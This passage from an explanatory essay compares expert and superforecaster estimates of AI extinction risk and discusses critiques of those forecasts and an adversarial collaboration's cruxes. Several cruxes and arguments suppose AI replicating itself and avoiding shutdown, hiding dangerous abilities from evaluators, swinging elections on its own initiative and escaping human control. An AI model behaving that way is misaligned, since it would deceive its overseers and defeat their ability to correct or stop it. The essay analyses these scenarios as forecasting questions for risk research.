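The study also included one question about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The proliferation specialists put the chance by 2022 at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. However, 25 years without one hardly distinguishes between the two forecasts, since they implied an 89% and an 82% chance of that outcome. If there had been a nuclear attack, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden catastrophe will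 always make top forecasters score worse than the public if they had considered it less likely than the public did.

The specialists were the less worried group in that study but the more worried group in the AI tournament. Trusting specialists as a general rule would therefore have lowered your estimate of nuclear war but would raise your estimate of AI extinction.

### Dickens's case against the aggregate forecasts

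Michael Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask*, concludes that no aggregate forecast of extinction looks reliable. Dickens normally accepts forecasts from Metaculus or prediction markets, and wanted to do the same here. But there is little evidence that people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over decades, and the tournament's two groups never converged.

Other sources gave estimates that seemed inconsistent. Metaculus put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%, but another set of its questions implied a 4% or 12% chance, depending on the averaging method, that the population would fall by more than 95%. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that this would happen through humans losing control of AI, although the narrower event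 can't be more likely than the broader one.

A commenter replied that the Metaculus figures needn't conflict. Losing 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million people, and the site's latest figures are consistent if forecasters saw a one-in-seven chance that those survivors would die too. The survey's inconsistency is harder to defend.

Dickens also suspects that people who give very low numbers "just don't understand the AI alignment problem", that is, how to make AI systems do what people intend. A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some support, since the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, replied that those with low estimates may understand the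 argument and reject its framing. He added that people interested in extinction are more likely to take part in these exercises, which would push the averages up.

Dickens ends up trusting a personal estimate of 50% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while calling that estimate poorly thought out. Existential catastrophe is a broader outcome than extinction. If nobody has shown that they can forecast this sort of event, Dickens hasn't either. The lack of a track record is a good reason to treat the 0.38% estimate as uncertain, but it doesn't support a figure over a hundred times higher.

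### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same lack of evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base costly restrictions on these estimates, because a forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

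Those numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, as people in a tournament do, luck would matter much less, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under the logarithmic score. If every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. "Undetectable" is therefore too strong, but 38 questions are far too few.

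Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters' estimates are probably biased upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure should choose the high end of their range. Others suspect the opposite, that short-range forecasting rewards people for ignoring disasters. Both effects are possible. Ignoring disasters slightly improves a forecaster's score if none occur, but greatly worsens it if one does. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for 2100, and six superforecasters answered exactly zero, so fear of the penalty can't have been universal.

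One reader objected that uncertainty weakens claims on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, and for that reason they leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Even if they are right about who has to justify a policy, that doesn't make a low estimate more accurate, and a government that ignores all the estimates still has to decide how much precaution is justified.

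They do accept forecasts of AI milestones, and say that skill at forecasting those is evidence of future skill. They also say that if they had to trust either group on extinction, they would trust the forecasting experts, because domain experts have done worse in past research. Their essay came out before the 2025 scores, in which the two groups were level overall but the superforecasters did worse on the AI milestones.

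### Questions due in 2030

The institute's published scores for the tournament stop at mid-2025, and the next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

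Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, and labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The last two concern AI's economic effects, on which the superforecasters' doubts have been tested less than on benchmarks. Others cover global temperature, clean energy, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which should show whether the same people stay accurate on questions that look further ahead.

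The extinction forecasts for 2030 will also resolve, but both groups' medians were so low that humanity's survival to that date would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

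## What sceptics and concerned participants learned from each other

A forecasting record can't show how high the risk would be if the superforecasters' reasoning about AI failed. That risk is s in the correction formula. One way to look for it is to ask people with low estimates what would change their minds, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

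### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers chose eleven sceptics from the 2022 tournament: nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put AI extinction below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Several had strong forecasting records on short-range questions.

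The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. Most sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind.

Both groups forecast existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and also an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. These figures aren't comparable with the tournament's 0.38% and 3%, because the outcome is different and the organisers picked people from the two ends of the debate. This selection explains how the sceptics could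 end up below the tournament's superforecasters even though they were forecasting a broader outcome.

Little of the change in participants' estimates came from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since each group could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately at the end. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned participants' own list. That argument was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

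### What would change the sceptics' minds

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They ended up forecasting 37 of them, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining case, in which it doesn't happen. These are the median sceptic's answers for five of the cruxes:

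| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
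| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The first four rows describe ways the sceptics could be wrong about AI, so the third column gives the sceptics' own values for s. All four are around 1%, which is also what the tournament's superforecasters gave when they assumed AGI by 2070. If s is 1%, someone with an estimate of 0.12% can allow for up to a 12% chance of being wrong, which seems reasonable.

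But a critic can also doubt the 1% estimate. It implies that a sceptic would still be 99% sure that AI would not destroy civilisation even after learning that it could copy itself and resist being shut down, which the sceptic had thought only 1% likely.

The answers also changed when people thought for longer, which suggests that neither side has a firm idea of what it would believe after a surprising event. After about ten minutes, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.25% if evaluators found the three abilities, and at 0.32% if the two disasters happened. After about an hour on nearly identical questions, the medians were 1.0% and 1.3%, roughly four times as high. (An appendix to the report gives 0.25%, not 1.0%, for the longer version of the first question.) The concerned participants' median for the two disasters fell from 37% to 17%.

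The row about superforecasters is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.1%. If you trust what your colleagues will believe in 2030, a 5% chance that they will then put the risk at 5% already contributes 0.25 percentage points to your estimate today. The sceptics avoided this problem by saying they would then raise their own estimates to only 1%, so they didn't fully trust even other superforecasters.

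The best crux for bringing the two groups together was whether METR, or another organisation with similar aims, would conclude that leading AI models had all three abilities. The concerned participants gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. If the sceptics had also said 25%, their other answers would imply a risk of about 0.3%. So even if they had badly underestimated the chance of this finding, correcting it would leave their risk estimate far below 20%.

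Rosenberg and colleagues expected this crux to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that would come from concerned participants worrying slightly less if 2030 passes without such a finding. The deadline is 31 December 2030, and the question can resolve earlier only if an evaluator reports all three abilities. Even then, people may dispute the result. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant renting backup servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder.

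The event in the mathematics crux has already happened. The crux's list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and an OpenAI system solved one of them in September 2026. The sceptics had given this event a 20% chance, compared with the concerned participants' 10%. By their own forecasts, it should barely change their estimates of the risk.

The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what the cruxes meant. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points if evaluators found the three abilities, but one would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile AI clever enough to have them would probably hide them. They also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year. One would move to 60%, because such growth would show that AI was powerful, and another to 1%, because it would show that people could control it.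 These participants can't all have the right account of the danger, so model uncertainty is a problem for the high estimates as well.

### Two ways of multiplying steps

One concerned participant said that sceptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants tend to do the same with what must go right for humanity to survive.

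Suppose extinction takes four steps: someone builds AI far beyond human ability, it develops goals that favour killing everyone, people fail to stop it, and it manages to reach the last survivors. If each step has a 20% chance, the chance of all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. At 40% each, it is 2.56%, so doubling the chance of each step makes extinction 16 times as likely. Now suppose instead that survival depends on four conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of extinction.

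None of these inputs looks extreme, and participants gave some similar figures. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few other sceptics would find that high. The result also depends on the number of conditions or steps. With eight conditions for survival at 90% each, the chance of failure is 57%, and with eight steps to extinction at 20% each, the chance of extinction is about one in 400,000.

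Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Forecasters who estimate each step separately treat them as independent, but the steps probably aren't independent. An AI that is good at evading human control is likely to be good at finding survivors too.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI turns out far more capable than the forecaster expects, and that each of the four steps to extinction then has an 80% chance. Otherwise, each step has about a 13% chance, so each step's average chance is still 20%. The chance of extinction is now 4.1%, about 26 times the original 0.16%, and nearly all of it comes from the cases where AI is far more capable than expected.

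Correlation has the opposite effect on the concerned participants' calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a world where each condition for survival has only a 30% chance of holding, and that otherwise each has about a 97% chance. Each condition's average chance of holding is still 90%, but the chance of failure falls from 34% to 21%. In the extreme case, where the steps on a list either all hold or all fail, the sceptic's answer would be 20% and the concerned participant's 10%.

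Multiplying separate guesses will probably give a sceptic too low an estimate and a concerned participant too high an estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated, so the size of either error is unknown.

### Base rates against theory

Each side accused the other of ignoring model uncertainty. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, because the world is complicated and tends not to follow them. One sceptic pointed to earlier alarms about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug, which many people found well reasoned at the time. The same sceptic added that nobody can yet check the theory behind AI risk by experiment or mathematics.

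The concerned participants distrusted base rates, because nothing like advanced AI has existed before. They also pointed out that different reference classes give different answers. New technologies have mostly changed the world slowly, but many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would carry on safely alongside something smarter.

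A long chain of untested reasoning is a fair reason to discount a 20% estimate, but it doesn't show how far to discount it. Similarly, if the concerned participants are right that no reference class fits, the sceptics should be less sure of 0.12%, but the lack of a good base rate is not evidence for 20%.

Neither group gave much weight to the other's authorities. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

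On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggested that the concerned side relies on long arguments because it has to explain why the future would break with the past, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another commenter accepted this explanation but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. This commenter also thought it a bad sign for such an argument if it fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records.

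The case for concern may not have to be long, however. The second commenter was more moved by a short version, that creating agents more powerful than humans could end with those agents in charge. One of the concerned participants also denied that the argument was convoluted, saying that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, and they don't know how to control what it would want. The short version avoids most of the multiplying of probabilities, but it gives little help in choosing between estimates of 1% and 20%.

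### Where the groups nearly agreed

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about outcomes over the next thousand years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. "Severe harm" meant AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
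|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm first occurring 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm first occurring 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers don't have to add up.)

These sceptics expected a long delay between the arrival of powerful AI and the point where AI, rather than humanity, mainly determines the future, so they were not relying on powerful AI failing to arrive. Their median date for AI reaching that point was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned participants. In their written reasons and in follow-up calls with three of them, sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies or governments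 might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

That delay is one part of their reasoning that could be wrong, since nobody has experienced what follows powerful AI. But an error about timing alone would not make the risk of extinction high. The sceptics' medians for the ways AI could cause extinction by 2100 add up to roughly 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for severe harm. Even if all the harm they expected over a thousand years came before 2100, and extinction made up the same share of it, the chance of extinction would be only about 0.2%.

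The sceptics would also have to be wrong about how bad the harm would be. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of their optimism. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic still gave a probability of only 1%, against 32% for the median concerned participant. The larger disagreement was over whether AI would develop goals that led it to kill people on that scale, and whether society would stop it. If AI advanced much faster than the sceptics expected, society would have less time to respond, so they could easily be wrong about timing and severity together.

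One LessWrong commenter thought the emphasis on extinction was misleading. They agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes in general, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as such outcomes. Someone can therefore give a fairly low estimate for extinction and still expect AI to go very badly.

### Had the sceptics already allowed for error?

Many participants in both groups said that forecasts this far ahead, including their own, are unreliable. We can't tell from this alone whether they adjusted their numbers to account for that unreliability, but the reasons they gave for changing them offer some evidence.

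One sceptic worked through a series of questions about the steps to catastrophe and got an answer about a hundredth of their existing estimate of 0.2%. They said they had been "hedging up", partly because 2100 was too far away to have any idea what would happen. Nearly all of the 0.2% was already an allowance for error, so correcting it for possible errors would count the same doubt twice. The sceptic later cut the estimate to 0.1%.

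Another sceptic started at 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, and then considered how likely they were to change their mind within seven years. They put the chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They realised that their forecast was therefore probably too low already, and raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Their first forecast did not properly allow for error, and their final one may not have either.

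The lowest initial forecast in the study, 0.0000001%, was a typing error. The participant had meant to enter one in a million, or 0.0001%, and later corrected it. (Their note gives the mistyped figure as one in ten million, although the published percentage is one in a billion.)

The double-counting reply works for some sceptics and fails badly for others, because their final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. The median was 0.12% and the mean was 0.46%, so a sceptic who thought each of the eleven equally likely to be right would have given an estimate well above the median. If the risk is 20% when a sceptic is wrong, as the median concerned participant believed, the sceptic at 2% could have allowed up to a 10% chance of being wrong, which is plausible. The median sceptic could have allowed at most a 0.6% chance, and the two at 0.0001% at most one in 200,000.

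### How much the deadlock proves

Each side had only eleven people, so one or two different recruits could have changed the medians noticeably. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that people may not be able to predict how they would react to future evidence. The concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response.

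People on the Effective Altruism Forum mainly disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics hardly changing their estimates. Some took it as a sign that the arguments for concern are weak. Others objected that the organisers had picked these forecasters because they were sceptical, so their failure to be persuaded is little evidence about superforecasters in general. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group replied that it is still some evidence, because the sceptics could have raised their estimates by a few percentage points if 80 hours of discussion had exposed flaws in their reasoning. A defender of the sceptics added that the tournament's superforecasters, whom nobody had picked for their views on AI, hadn't changed their estimates much either.

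The selection problem applies equally to the concerned group, who also heard the other side's best arguments and mostly kept their views. Their forecasting credentials were not obviously worse. One commenter noted that several of them had records on short-range geopolitical questions at least as good as the superforecasters'.
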